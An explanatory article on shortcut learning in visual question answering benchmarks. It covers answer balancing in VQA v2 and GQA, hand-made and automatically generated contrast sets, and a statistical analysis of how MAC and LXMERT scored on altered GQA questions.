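# Contrast sets and automatically generated perturbations as tests for shortcut learning in vision-language benchmarks

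## Shortcuts, contrast sets and how they are scored

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering questions about an image, such as what colour the bus is or whether the dog is to the left of the chair. The systems that do this are vision-language models, which take in images and text and output text or a matching score. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images, questions and correct answers. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. A contrast set is a check on that score. Researchers build one by changing a detail in benchmark items so that a different answer becomes correct, then test whether the model's answer changes too.

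A model can answer many questions about images correctly without using the images. In *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), Goyal, Khot and colleagues found that in the original 2015 VQA dataset, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". In their most extreme example, a program that always answers "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" scores 87% on them without reading the rest of the question or using the image. The question writers could see the image, and people rarely ask whether a photograph contains a clock tower unless it does.

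Always answering "yes" here is a shortcut, a decision rule that works on a benchmark but does not require the ability the benchmark is meant to test. The words "Do you see a" are a spurious feature, a property of the input that correlates with the correct answer in the data but does not make it correct. Because these words are in the question, a text-only model (often called "blind" in papers), which receives the text of a test item without the image, can also exploit them. A model has a language prior if it relies on the question's wording or on general knowledge regardless of what the image shows.

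Images carry spurious features too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that recognise cows on pasture but fail on cows at the beach, because they relied on grass as a sign of a cow. It also describes a pneumonia detector that learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and could then predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

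### Why an ordinary test set rewards shortcuts

Machine-learning researchers usually collect one pool of data and split it at random into a training set and a test set. The test set can detect a model that has only memorised its training items, but not one that relies on a pattern running through the whole pool, because both sets contain that pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed, so it had learned position. At least three rules fit the original data: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller).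 Test pictures drawn from the same distribution cannot distinguish these rules. To rule one out, the experimenter has to break the correlation it depends on. Randomising the sizes, for example, makes pixel counting fail.

Newer benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10,000 additional questions made from the same templates as VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos. The model's score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement did not depend on the video. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2".

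Brown and colleagues call such regularities statistical shortcuts and distinguish them from knowledge-based ones, such as answering "How tall is the refrigerator?" from knowing how tall refrigerators usually are. On MMMU, a benchmark heavy in specialist knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Training a smaller text-only model on MMMU's own questions and answers barely improved its accuracy, which suggests that GPT-4o's success came from what it already knew. Balancing a benchmark's answers can remove statistical shortcuts but leaves knowledge-based ones in place.

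The way a benchmark's makers alter items can also leave a generation artifact, a trace from which the answer can be guessed. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, and trains simple classifiers to distinguish them using only the question text. On two parts of a benchmark called MM-UPD, the classifiers scored 100% and 99.8% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The makers of MM-UPD had produced the unanswerable questions by deleting answer options or filling in standard templates, and both methods leave traces in the text.

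### Balancing the answers: VQA v2 and GQA

Two datasets from the late 2010s tried to remove shortcuts at the source, and much of the later work builds on them.

The first is VQA v2, which Goyal and colleagues made by adding a second image for each question in the 2015 dataset. They balanced the answers question by question because a dataset with equal numbers of yeses and noes overall could still have answers that were predictable from a question's opening words. For example, the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions starting "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of questions starting "Is the man standing".

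Paid workers saw an image with its question and answer, along with the 24 most similar images in the collection. They were asked to pick one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. If the question was "What is the woman doing?", the chosen image had to show a woman. Ten other workers then answered the question for the chosen image, and their most common answer was used as the correct one. The resulting dataset had about 1.1 million question-image pairs, nearly twice the original number.

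The procedure did not always produce an image with a different answer. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable image among the 24, often because the object was small or the alternative was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9%, the new majority answer was the same as the old one.

Models trained on the old data did worse on the new data. The accuracy of the 2016 VQA competition winner fell from 60.4% to 54.2% overall, and from 81.2% to 70.4% on yes/no questions. The changed answers are enough to account for an overall drop of that size, because a text-only model fell by 6.8 points, while the three models that used images fell by 6.1 to 6.8 points. The drop need not mean that the new items are harder to see, even though the paired images look alike.

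Goyal and colleagues also scored the images in pairs, using an early measure similar to the one contrast sets use. One of their models, trained on the old data, answered correctly for both images in only 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer for both in 59.9%. After training on balanced data, it answered correctly for both images in 17.7% of pairs.

In GQA (Hudson and Manning, 2019), by contrast, a program writes the questions. It starts from scene graphs, which are structured annotations that list an image's objects, their attributes and the relations between them, such as a red apple on a white table. The program uses the graph to fill in sentence patterns from a set of 524, and each question comes with a formal sequence of steps for finding its answer. For "What color is the apple on the white table?" the steps are to select the tables, keep the white one, find the apple on it and read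 off the colour. For questions whose answer is "no", the program picks a plausible but false alternative, such as asking whether a red apple is green.

This gave 22 million questions. Hudson and Manning then sorted them into groups, such as all questions about the colour of apples, and removed questions until the common answers in each group were less dominant. About 1.7 million remained. They left the most frequent answer in each group as the most frequent because they wanted to keep some of the world's real tendencies. In their main results, a text-only model scored 41.1%, the best model 54.1% and people 89.3%.

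They criticised VQA v2 for leaving 29% of its questions without a partner and for doing little about open questions. But GQA balances answers over groups of questions, which does not guarantee that each question has a close partner with a different answer. Its annotations also contain mistakes. *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* (2021) reports a manual check of 600 GQA questions that found six kinds of problem, including scene graphs that did not match the image and questions that could refer to more than one object. These ambiguous questions make up about 2.9% of the balanced training and validation data.

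GQA's "consistency" score takes the questions a model answered correctly and measures its average accuracy on other questions whose answers follow from them. For example, a model that correctly calls an apple red should also answer that it is not green. People score 98.4%, and the best model of 2019 scored 81.6%. This score is different from contrast consistency, which is stricter and is described next.

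### The contrast set

The term "contrast set" comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020). Gardner and colleagues were concerned about systematic gaps, which are combinations of input and answer that should occur in a dataset but rarely do. Since filling every gap is infeasible, they proposed filling the gaps around a few hundred test items.

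The item at the centre of such a neighbourhood is the pivot, *x*. Suppose there is some measure of distance *d* between inputs. The local decision boundary around *x* is then the set of all inputs *x′* close to it, each with its correct answer *y′*:

{ (*x′*, *y′*) : *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε }

This is an unusual use of "boundary", which normally means the surface that separates one answer from another. Sentences don't form a continuous space in which to draw a surface, but a list of points with their correct answers gives the same information. A contrast set *C*(*x*) is any sample from this neighbourhood, typically of points whose answer differs from the pivot's. Because it is only a sample, a model that answers every point in it correctly may still fail elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

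A model *f* passes the set if *f*(*x′*) = *y′* for every item in *C*(*x*). Contrast consistency is the share of sets that it passes:

consistency = (number of sets in which every answer is correct) ÷ (number of sets)

Gardner and colleagues include the original item in the set when they compute contrast consistency. A model gets credit for a set only if it answers every item correctly.

In practice, there is no formula for the distance *d* or the method of sampling. Experts, ideally the people who made the dataset, decide which small changes matter. An edit should be small so that it leaves the item's spurious features in place. If the misleading words or the telltale background stay the same while the correct answer changes, a shortcut that used to give the right answer now gives the wrong one. Gardner and colleagues also advise against looking at a model's outputs while writing the edits,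 which would bias the set towards that model's quirks, and against adding difficulties that the original test did not have.

A perturbation is any small, controlled change to a test item. Contrast sets rely mainly on label-changing edits, which change the correct answer. Label-preserving edits, such as paraphrases, keep the correct answer the same.

Contrast sets differ from adversarial examples, the better-known way of making a model fail with small changes, in whether the correct answer changes. A standard adversarial example is a label-preserving edit found by searching for a change in the model's output. For example, the image still shows a panda, but the model no longer answers "panda". In a contrast set, the edit changes the correct answer, and the model typically fails by keeping its original answer. Gardner and colleagues call the two "almost the methodological opposite" of each other.

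Some researchers use "adversarial" more broadly. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, describes "invariance-based" adversarial examples, where the true label changes but the model's prediction does not. He found that classifiers trained to withstand tiny label-preserving changes were more vulnerable to these examples than ordinary classifiers. Training a model to ignore small differences can evidently make it ignore ones that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a way to produce such examples without consulting any model, and the result is very close to a contrast set for digits. In one illustration, the program aligns an image of a handwritten 8 with a similar image of a 3 and copies over parts of the difference. The attempt succeeds only if human judges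 settle on a new label, with a 70% threshold for agreement.

### A hand-made set of image pairs

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, of which only NLVR2 involves images. Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018) presented NLVR2 in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*. The task is to decide whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs.

NLVR2 was already designed to make language priors of little use. Each writer saw four pairs of similar photographs and had to write a sentence that was true of two pairs and false of the other two, so the sentence alone does not show whether it is true of a given pair. A text-only model scored 51.1% on the public test set, the same as answering "true" every time, and an image-only model scored 51.9%. People averaged about 96%.

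For the contrast sets, five annotators changed either the sentence or one of the photographs. In the published example, the original sentence correctly describes two chow dogs of similar colour and pose face to face in one image. Three separate edits to the sentence change the dogs to cats, their number to three, and their colours to different ones. A fourth edit keeps the sentence but replaces a photograph. The sentence is false in all four versions. Other edits changed "at least one" to "exactly one", or an orange glass to a green one.

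The 479 sets contained 994 altered items (an appendix gives 983). The model tested was LXMERT, a 2019 vision-language model then at or near the best available. It scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the altered items, and it passed 30.1% of the sets. A simple language prior is a poor explanation for the drop, because the sentences alone do not reveal the answers in the original data. Either LXMERT had learned some subtler regularity linking sentence and image, or the altered items were harder.

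The usual way to check whether contrast items are harder than the originals is to test people on both. Gardner and colleagues did this for four of their text-only datasets, with team members answering items that others had written. Accuracy fell from 94.3% on the original items to 93.9% on the contrast items for film reviews, and from 91.5% to 90.3% for arguments for and against a claim. On two reading-comprehension datasets, it fell from 95.2% to 88.4% and from 76.0% to 73.0%. They did not make this comparison for NLVR2, the only dataset with images, so its contrast items may be harder than the originals.

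Editing an NLVR2 sentence took about thirty seconds, and editing an image took about two minutes. At those rates, a thousand items take between 8 and 33 hours, depending on the mix of sentence and image edits. Most of the other datasets took one to three minutes per item, and sentence parsing, where the annotator must also redraw the grammatical structure, took around fifteen. This is little work compared with building a new dataset, but it requires experts and produces about a thousand items.

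### What the scores mean

Consistency scores look alarmingly low partly because a model gets credit for a set only if it answers every item correctly. On *k* independent yes/no items, guessing gets all of them right with probability 0.5^*k*. A model that is right 90% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, does so with probability 0.9^*k*, which is about 66% for four items.

| Items in the set, original included | Guessing | 80% accurate, errors independent | 90% accurate, errors independent |
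|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 81% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 73% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 41% | 66% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26% | 53% |

Two consistency scores are therefore comparable only when the sets are the same size. The NLVR2 sets have about two altered items each, or three items with the original, so guessing would give a consistency of roughly 12.5%. If LXMERT's errors were independent, its accuracies would give a consistency of 28.5% (0.764 × 0.611 × 0.611), close to the 30.1% it actually got. So its low consistency mostly follows from the two accuracies.

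The floor for accuracy on altered yes/no items is 100% minus the model's accuracy on the originals, rather than 50%. A model scores this if it ignores the label-changing edits and repeats its first answers, because it then gets an altered item right exactly when it got the original wrong. A model with 76.4% accuracy on the originals would score 23.6%, with a consistency of zero. With more than two possible answers it could score even lower, since a wrong first answer may also be wrong for the altered item. LXMERT's 61.1% is far above 23.6%, and it clearly responded to many of the edits.

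It is harder to tell from accuracy alone how many items were affected. A model would score about 61% if it missed 29% of the edits entirely and handled the rest as well as it handled the originals. It would also score about 61% if it instead guessed on 58% of the altered items.

If the original item were not counted, a model could pass some sets by giving the same answer every time. In the set about the chow dogs, every altered version is false, so a model that always answers "false" gets all of them right but fails the set because it gets the original wrong.

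### The doubt about automation

Writing an edit by hand takes thirty seconds to two minutes, and Gardner and colleagues thought programs could automate only some of this work. A program can paraphrase a sentence by translating it into another language and back, or replace words by rule, and so fill in part of the neighbourhood around a pivot. Edits that change the correct answer are harder to automate, because in most cases the program would already have to be able to do the task. For example, a program that changes "at least one dog" to "exactly one dog" can determine whether the sentence has become false only by counting the dogs in the photograph, which is what the model is being tested on. They recommended using programs for the easier examples and reserving annotators' time for the ones that change the answer.

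## How GQA questions were altered automatically

GQA's scene graphs list the objects in each photograph, so a program can count the dogs, for example, without analyzing the image. In *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs*, Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) used these graphs to automatically make nearly 29,000 edits that change the correct answer.

Let *G* be the scene graph of an image, *q* a question about the image, and answer(*q*, *G*) the answer that a program can read off the graph. The program changes part of *q* to get a new question *q′*, and keeps it only if

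answer(*q′*, *G*) ≠ answer(*q*, *G*)

The method then takes answer(*q′*, *G*) as the correct answer to the new question. This addresses Gardner and colleagues' doubt about automation, because people had already done the visual part when they annotated Visual Genome, the collection of photographs that GQA draws on. The weakness is that the computed answer is guaranteed to be right for the photograph only if the graph agrees with it.

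### Finding the questions and their objects

Bitton and colleagues chose six question templates that recur in GQA and wrote a regular expression for each, which is a pattern that matches text with some fixed and some variable parts. For example, "Is there a fence near the puddle?" matches the template "Are there X near the Y?", and the pattern extracts "fence" as X and "puddle" as Y.

The templates have only five different wordings because two of them share "Is the X Rel the Y?" The program replaces an object in one and the relation (Rel) in the other. The counts below come from the paper's breakdown of model accuracy by template.

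| Template | Published example of a change | Original questions | Altered questions, up to 5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| On which side is the X? | dishwasher → dishes | 2,538 | 5,662 |
| What color is the X? | cat → jacket | 4,654 | 12,498 |
| Are there X near the Y? | cats → bush | 382 | 1,320 |
| Do you see X or Y? | laptops → headphones | 1,506 | 6,679 |
| Is the X Rel the Y? (object replaced) | boy → zebra | 766 | 1,392 |
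| Is the X Rel the Y? (relation replaced) | right → left | 1,417 | 1,417 |
| Total | | 11,263 | 28,968 |

Colour questions make up 43% of the altered questions, and questions about what is near what make up less than 5%.

Next, the program has to find the objects in the graph that the question's words refer to, a step called grounding. Often the graph contains the same word. If it doesn't, the program tries the singular or plural form ("dogs" in the question, "dog" in the graph), synonyms ("motorbike" and "motorcycle") and hyponyms, which are narrower terms ("animal" in the question, "dog" in the graph).

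Broader and narrower terms need care. If a picture contains a cat, it contains an animal, and if it contains no animals, it contains no cats, but neither inference works in reverse. For example, if the graph lists a batter but no "person", a check that only compared words would let the program ask about a person as something absent from the picture, and the computed answer "no" would be wrong.

### Choosing a replacement

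A question about one object, such as "What color is the helmet?", has no answer if the object isn't in the image, so the program has to pick a replacement that is in the image's graph and has a different colour. For these templates, Bitton and colleagues say they choose an object whose name is textually similar to the original, as with "dishwasher" and "dishes". Their other examples include cat to jacket and bat to helmet, so the criterion must be loose, perhaps because one photograph offers few candidates. The paper doesn't define the similarity measure, so anyone rebuilding the method would need the published code.

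When a question mentions two objects, the program replaces the first with an object that tends to occur with the second in other GQA scene graphs. This keeps the question plausible. A model could answer "no" to an implausible question, such as "Is there a submarine near the puddle?", from its language prior alone.

The program checks the new answer differently depending on the direction of the change. To turn "Is there any fence near the players?" (yes) into "Are there any trees near the players?" (no), it finds the players in the graph and confirms that none of the objects near them is a tree. To turn a "no" into a "yes", it needs an object that is present, as when "Is the catcher to the right of an umpire?" (no) becomes "Is the catcher to the right of a batter?" (yes).

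When a question contains "or", replacing one object is enough to change the answer from "no" to "yes", as when "bakers or photographers" becomes "spectators or photographers" for a picture with spectators. But if both objects are present, replacing only one leaves the answer at "yes". One published example replaces both, changing "a pillow or couch" to "a dress or a carpet", although Bitton and colleagues state that an altered question differs from the original in a single element.

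Their main worked example is a photograph with a zebra, a puddle and a wooden fence:

1. The original question is "Is there a fence near the puddle?" and its answer is "yes".
2. The regular expression identifies the template and extracts X = fence and Y = puddle.
3. The program samples another object, "wall", and confirms that the scene graph contains no wall.
4. It writes "Is there a wall near the puddle?" and records the answer as "no".

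The check in step 3 is stricter than the one for the trees because it covers the whole graph, not just the objects near the puddle. It is also safer because annotators do not record every relation, so a tree could be in the graph and stand near the players without a recorded relation between them. The example also departs from the general rule for two-object questions, since the program picks "wall" at random rather than for its association with puddles.

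Changing a relation is simpler because it doesn't require finding a new object. For example, "Is the puddle to the left of the zebra?" (yes) becomes "Is the puddle to the right of the zebra?" (no). "Left" has only one opposite, so the table shows 1,417 altered questions for 1,417 originals. Hudson and Manning added the left and right relations to the graphs using the objects' positions, for pairs where they could determine the relation safely.

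The program produces nothing if it cannot find a change that works. In one photograph, the answer to "Is the pillow to the left of a cat?" is "no", and the graph has no relation between a pillow and a cat. Changing "left" to "right" would not give a "yes", so the program does not change the relation. It can still replace "cat" with "teddy bear", because the pillow is to the left of a teddy bear. If no replacement satisfies what the question assumes, the program skips the question to avoid producing an unanswerable one.

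Finally, the program repairs the grammar and checks that the new question is not already in GQA. It adds "a" or "an" before a singular countable noun but not before a word like "water", and switches between "is" and "are" as needed. It does not swap "the" and "a", because "near the boy" implies that there is a boy in the picture. The repairs are imperfect, and one published example reads "What color is the christmas lights?"

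### How many questions this produced

Bitton and colleagues' patterns match 11,263 questions in the validation set, or 8.5% of its 132,062 questions. They report 29,000 matches, about 22%, but their accuracy breakdown shows that this is the number of altered questions, with up to five for each original. In the training set, they added about 80,000 altered questions to 943,000 originals, which is also 8.5%.

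The paper's tables also disagree on the number of altered questions, and it gives no reason.

| Table in the paper | Up to 1 per original | Up to 3 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by template, and consistency scores | 11,263 | 23,236 | 28,968 |
| Summary of the validation set | 12,962 | 26,189 | 32,802 |
| Altered questions by template (added up) | 11,195 | 23,424 | 29,675 |

The numbers in the top row are the right ones for interpreting the models' scores. The consistency table labels them "Contrast sets", but they count altered questions. If a contrast set is an original question with all its altered versions, every column has 11,263 sets, and the number of altered questions per set rises from one to an average of 2.6.

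Altering the questions on a MacBook Pro took less than an hour per template for the validation set and less than three hours per template for the training set, for a total of less than 24 hours. Writing 28,968 questions by hand would take about 240 hours at thirty seconds each, the time an NLVR2 sentence took.

### The check with people

To check the computed answers, Bitton and colleagues sampled 1,106 question-answer pairs, one original and one altered for each of 553 images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered the questions without knowing which were altered. Their answers matched the expected ones for 76.6% of the original questions and 72.3% of the altered ones.

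A gap of 4.3 points is small compared with the 13 to 17 points the two models lost. It could also be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points if the two groups of 553 are treated as independent. Bitton and colleagues attribute most of the gap, 3.5 points, to objects that were in the image or the graph but not both.

The low human scores on both kinds of question are more concerning. People disagreed with the expected answer on more than a quarter of the altered questions and almost a quarter of the originals, whereas Hudson and Manning had measured human accuracy at 89.3% on 4,000 random GQA questions. Bitton and colleagues suggest that the questions matching their templates are more ambiguous than average. The procedure may also have contributed to the difference, since Hudson and Manning took the majority of five answers to each question, and their form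 suggested words from GQA's answer list that were close to what the worker had typed.

The workers agreed with one another fairly well. The usual measure of this is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The workers' kappa was 0.679, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On yes/no questions with evenly split answers, two workers with that kappa would give the same answer about 84% of the time. Workers disagreed with the program on 27.7% of the altered questions. Because workers also disagreed with each other, some of those cases will come from workers' mistakes or questions with more than one reasonable answer rather than wrong labels.

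### Errors in the scene graphs

Bitton and colleagues show three altered questions with faulty answers, each caused by a different kind of error in the graph:

- **Several instances of an object.** The question is "On which side of the photo are the bananas?" and the computed answer is "right". The graph lists bananas on the right, but there are bananas elsewhere in the photograph too.
- **A missing object.** The computed answer to "Do you see either a brown chair or couch in this picture?" is "no", but there is a couch on the left that nobody annotated.
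- **A wrong annotation.** The computed answer to "Do you see either any windows or fences?" is "yes", because an annotator put the label "windows" on a person's shirt.

Errors like these also affect GQA's own questions. *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* reports a manual review of 600 questions, in which 5.8% could refer to more than one object, 4.3% asked about an object that was not clearly visible, and 6.7% had a wrong answer. The search of the scene graphs found about half the rate of questions that could refer to more than one object (2.9%), but it covered other parts of GQA and could not find objects missing from the graphs.

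Because Visual Genome did not list everything in an image, Hudson and Manning also ran object detectors when a question depended on an object being absent or the only one of its kind. If they could not confirm that an object was unique, they described it more fully, as in "the apple to the left of the white refrigerator". Bitton and colleagues describe no detector check, and their replacements can remove the fuller descriptions. One of their examples turns "the bat the batter is holding" into "the helmet", which is ambiguous if the picture contains two helmets. The altered questions may therefore be somewhat less reliable than the originals.

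Choosing plausible replacements adds to the risk, because an object that often appears in similar scenes is more likely to be in the photograph without having been recorded. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) measured this in *RePOPE* by having two people relabel the images in POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in an image. For questions whose answer should be "no", the object was in fact present in 0.3% of cases when it was picked at random, 2.6% when it was a common object, and 2.2% when it often occurred with the objects in the image. The shares of unclear cases were 1.3%, 4.4% and 7.3%, respectively. POPE uses only 80 kinds of object, and annotators had searched every image for all of them. GQA has 1,740 kinds of object and its graphs are less complete, so the problem is probably worse there.

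Labels for objects marked as present can also be wrong. Neuhaus and Hein found errors in 9.3% of POPE's "yes" answers, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle. Altering a question so that its answer changes from "no" to "yes" therefore isn't necessarily safer than the reverse.

Better filtering removes some of these errors. For *CARETS*, Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan (2022) used nearly 200 templates to build pairs of questions from the same validation graphs. When choosing an absent object to ask about, their program excluded every object in the graph, the broader terms for those objects, and their parts (a tyre, for example, if the graph listed a car). People still matched the expected answers only about 83% of the time on the reworded and reordered questions, though the scoring was strict. A question counted as wrong if most of the five workers called it ambiguous or if no answer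 had a majority.

### What the method cannot reach

The six templates draw on only about four of the 23 question types that Hudson and Manning list for GQA. They leave out questions about materials, the weather, what someone is wearing, who is taller, and whether two things are the same colour. With more patterns, the method could probably cover many of these, since the graphs contain the answers. It could not cover questions that require reading text in the image, explaining why something is happening, or using outside knowledge, because GQA has no such questions and its graphs lack the information.

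The method also needs a scene graph for every image, which most datasets lack. Even for GQA, it works only on the training and validation sets, because Hudson and Manning have not released the graphs for the test images.

Models can now generate scene graphs for images that lack them. *ProVision* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) did this by combining models that detect objects, outline them, estimate their distance, and name their attributes and relations. Programs then used the graphs to write questions and answers. These were meant as training data, and data from hand-made graphs usually worked better than data from generated ones.

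Building a contrast set from a generated scene graph brings back the difficulty that Gardner and colleagues raised, because the answers again depend on how accurately a model recognises what is in the image. The best attribute model that Zhang and colleagues tested had 90% precision, so one in ten of the attributes it assigned was wrong. If that rate held for colours, about a tenth of the answers to altered colour questions would also be wrong. The accuracy of answers about absent objects would depend instead on how often the detector misses an object.

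## What the GQA contrast sets showed about two models

Bitton and colleagues tested their altered questions on MAC and LXMERT, the two highest-ranked models on GQA's leaderboard with public code at the time. MAC, which Hudson and Manning introduced in 2018, processes a question in steps, attending to different words and parts of the image at each one. LXMERT, which was also evaluated on the hand-made NLVR2 test, was trained much more extensively. Tan and Bansal (2019) pretrained it on 9.18 million pairs of images and sentences, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on one dataset at a time.

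MAC's accuracy fell from 64.9% on the original questions to 51.5% on the altered ones, and LXMERT's fell from 83.9% to 67.2%. Human annotators' accuracy fell by 4.3 points. In the breakdown by template, which includes up to five altered questions per original, the falls were very uneven. The last two rows of the table group the templates using their sizes.

| Template | LXMERT, original → altered | Points lost | MAC, original → altered | Points lost |
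|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the X Rel the Y? (relation replaced) | 93% → 55% | 38 | 71% → 38% | 33 |
| Do you see X or Y? | 95% → 65% | 30 | 88% → 53% | 35 |
| Is the X Rel the Y? (object replaced) | 96% → 69% | 27 | 85% → 44% | 41 |
| Are there X near the Y? | 98% → 79% | 19 | 85% → 66% | 19 |
| On which side is the X? | 94% → 81% | 13 | 68% → 57% | 11 |
| What color is the X? | 69% → 62% | 7 | 49% → 49% | 0 |
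| All six | 84% → 67% | 17 | 65% → 52% | 13 |
| All except colour | 94% → 71% | 23 | 76% → 53% | 23 |
| The four yes/no templates | 95% → 66% | 29 | 81% → 51% | 30 |

Colour questions, which make up about two-fifths of the data, reduce the overall drop in accuracy. On them, MAC lost nothing and LXMERT lost 7 points. On the other questions, both models lost about 23 points. On the four yes/no templates, MAC's accuracy fell to about chance.

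Bitton and colleagues suggest that accuracy on colour questions changed so little because the models were already poor at them, as these questions have many possible answers and the right one is partly a matter of opinion. Another likely reason is that the altered questions contain little that could mislead a model. Replacing the cat with the jacket, for example, gives "What color is the jacket?", which is an ordinary GQA question. A model that ignored the new noun and gave the original object's colour would get almost every altered question wrong, so MAC's 49% accuracy means that it did take the noun into account.

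The models did worse on templates with two objects, as Bitton and colleagues expected. In these templates, the edit keeps most of the original question. "Do you see laptops or cameras?" and "Do you see headphones or cameras?" differ by only one word, and any cue in the words they share now points to the wrong answer.

### How often the answer failed to change

The relation template makes the cleanest edit of the six because it only swaps "left" and "right". It also produces exactly one altered question per original, so a model's accuracies on the original and altered questions limit how often it can have given the same answer to both.

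*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) works out limits of this kind. If a model correctly answers *a* of the 2*n* questions in *n* pairs, it gets both answers right in at least *a* − *n* pairs (or zero, if that is negative) and at most *a*/2. Knowing the accuracy on original and altered questions separately allows tighter limits.

Let *p* be the accuracy on the originals, *q* the accuracy on the altered questions, and *b* the share of pairs in which both answers are right. Assume the model answers only "yes" or "no".

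1. The two correct answers in a pair are opposites. If the model is right both times, its answers differ. If it is wrong both times, they also differ. It has therefore repeated its answer exactly when it is right once and wrong once.
2. The share of pairs with one right answer is (*p* − *b*) + (*q* − *b*), or *p* + *q* − 2*b*.
3. The share *b* cannot be larger than *p* or *q*. It also cannot be smaller than *p* + *q* − 1, because the share of pairs with at least one right answer is *p* + *q* − *b*, which cannot exceed 1.
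4. For LXMERT, *p* = 0.93 and *q* = 0.55, so *b* lies between 0.48 and 0.55. The share of repeated answers, 1.48 − 2*b*, lies between 38% and 52%.
5. For MAC, *p* = 0.71 and *q* = 0.38, so *b* lies between 0.09 and 0.38. The share of repeated answers, 1.09 − 2*b*, lies between 33% and 91%.

LXMERT therefore gave the same answer in at least 38% of pairs where "left" and "right" had been swapped. It changed its answer in at least 48% of them, so the relation word had some effect. MAC may have given the same answer in anywhere from a third of pairs to nearly all of them, which is too wide a range to show much.

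The same calculation works for the other yes/no templates if each original question has only one altered version, and Bitton and colleagues also report accuracies for that setting.

| Template, one altered question per original | Same answer twice, MAC | Same answer twice, LXMERT |
|---|---|---|
| Are there X near the Y? | 13–43% | 14–18% |
| Do you see X or Y? | 35–59% | 32–42% |
| Is the X Rel the Y? (object replaced) | 43–73% | 29–37% |
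| Is the X Rel the Y? (relation replaced) | 33–91% | 38–52% |

The assumption that models answer only "yes" or "no" is nearly true. Hudson and Manning found that about 96% of MAC's answers on GQA were of the right kind, such as a colour for a colour question. The accuracies were published as whole percentages, so each limit could be off by about a point.

These limits hold even if some labels are wrong, because they depend only on the two recorded answers being opposites. But when a label is wrong, a model that gives the same answer to both questions may not be making a mistake. If there is a puddle on each side of the zebra, for example, "yes" is a fair answer to both questions.

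The limits also don't show why an answer stayed the same. A model that overlooked the swap would repeat its answer every time, but one that guessed at random between the two answers to the altered question would repeat it half the time, and LXMERT's range includes 50%. MAC's 38% on the altered questions is harder to explain by guessing. Over 1,417 questions, random guesses would rarely score more than 3 points away from 50%, so something was pushing MAC towards the wrong answer.

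### Consistency on larger sets

For LXMERT, Bitton and colleagues also report contrast consistency, which fell from 63.4% to 46.1% as they added altered questions. They take this to suggest that a model can answer a question correctly and still fail on variations of it.

However, consistency is bound to fall as sets grow. If errors are independent, consistency for a set with *k* altered questions is roughly 0.839 × *q*^*k*, where *q* is the accuracy on altered questions.

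| Altered questions per original | Average number | Accuracy on altered questions | Consistency if errors were independent | Actual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 1.0 | 66% | 55% | 63.4% |
| Up to 3 | 2.1 | 67% | 37% | 51.1% |
| Up to 5 | 2.6 | 67% | 30% | 46.1% |

The estimates for the larger sets are slightly low because they assume every set is average in size. Calculating template by template raises the last estimate from 30% to about 34%. Even so, LXMERT was more consistent than it would have been if its errors were scattered at random, and its consistency fell by 17 points rather than the 21 to 25 expected from random errors. The decline with set size is therefore not evidence of any fragility beyond what the 67% accuracy already shows.

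Johnson and Marasović address this problem with relative consistency, the probability that an equally accurate model, with its correct answers scattered at random, would be no more consistent than the model being tested. In one of their examples, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency scores 93%, while a model with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency scores only 37%. The second model is better, but its accuracy alone could explain its consistency. For LXMERT's 11,263 pairs, random scattering would give about 56% consistency, with very little spread, so its 63.4% corresponds to a relative consistency of practically 100%.

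This result is less favorable than it sounds, because the measure assumes that all questions are equally hard. If some photographs are dark or badly annotated, errors will cluster in the questions about them regardless of how the model answers.

LXMERT got both questions right in 63.4% of pairs, only the original right in 20.5%, only the altered question right in about 3%, and neither right in about 13%. If its errors on the two questions had been independent, it would have got only the altered question right in about 11% of pairs. Instead, it tended to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, as it would if some photographs were harder than others.

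### Surface cues and the rival explanations

Bitton and colleagues conclude that both models do worse outside their training distribution, and that GQA's balancing did not remove every shortcut. Other explanations are possible, and they apply to some templates more than others.

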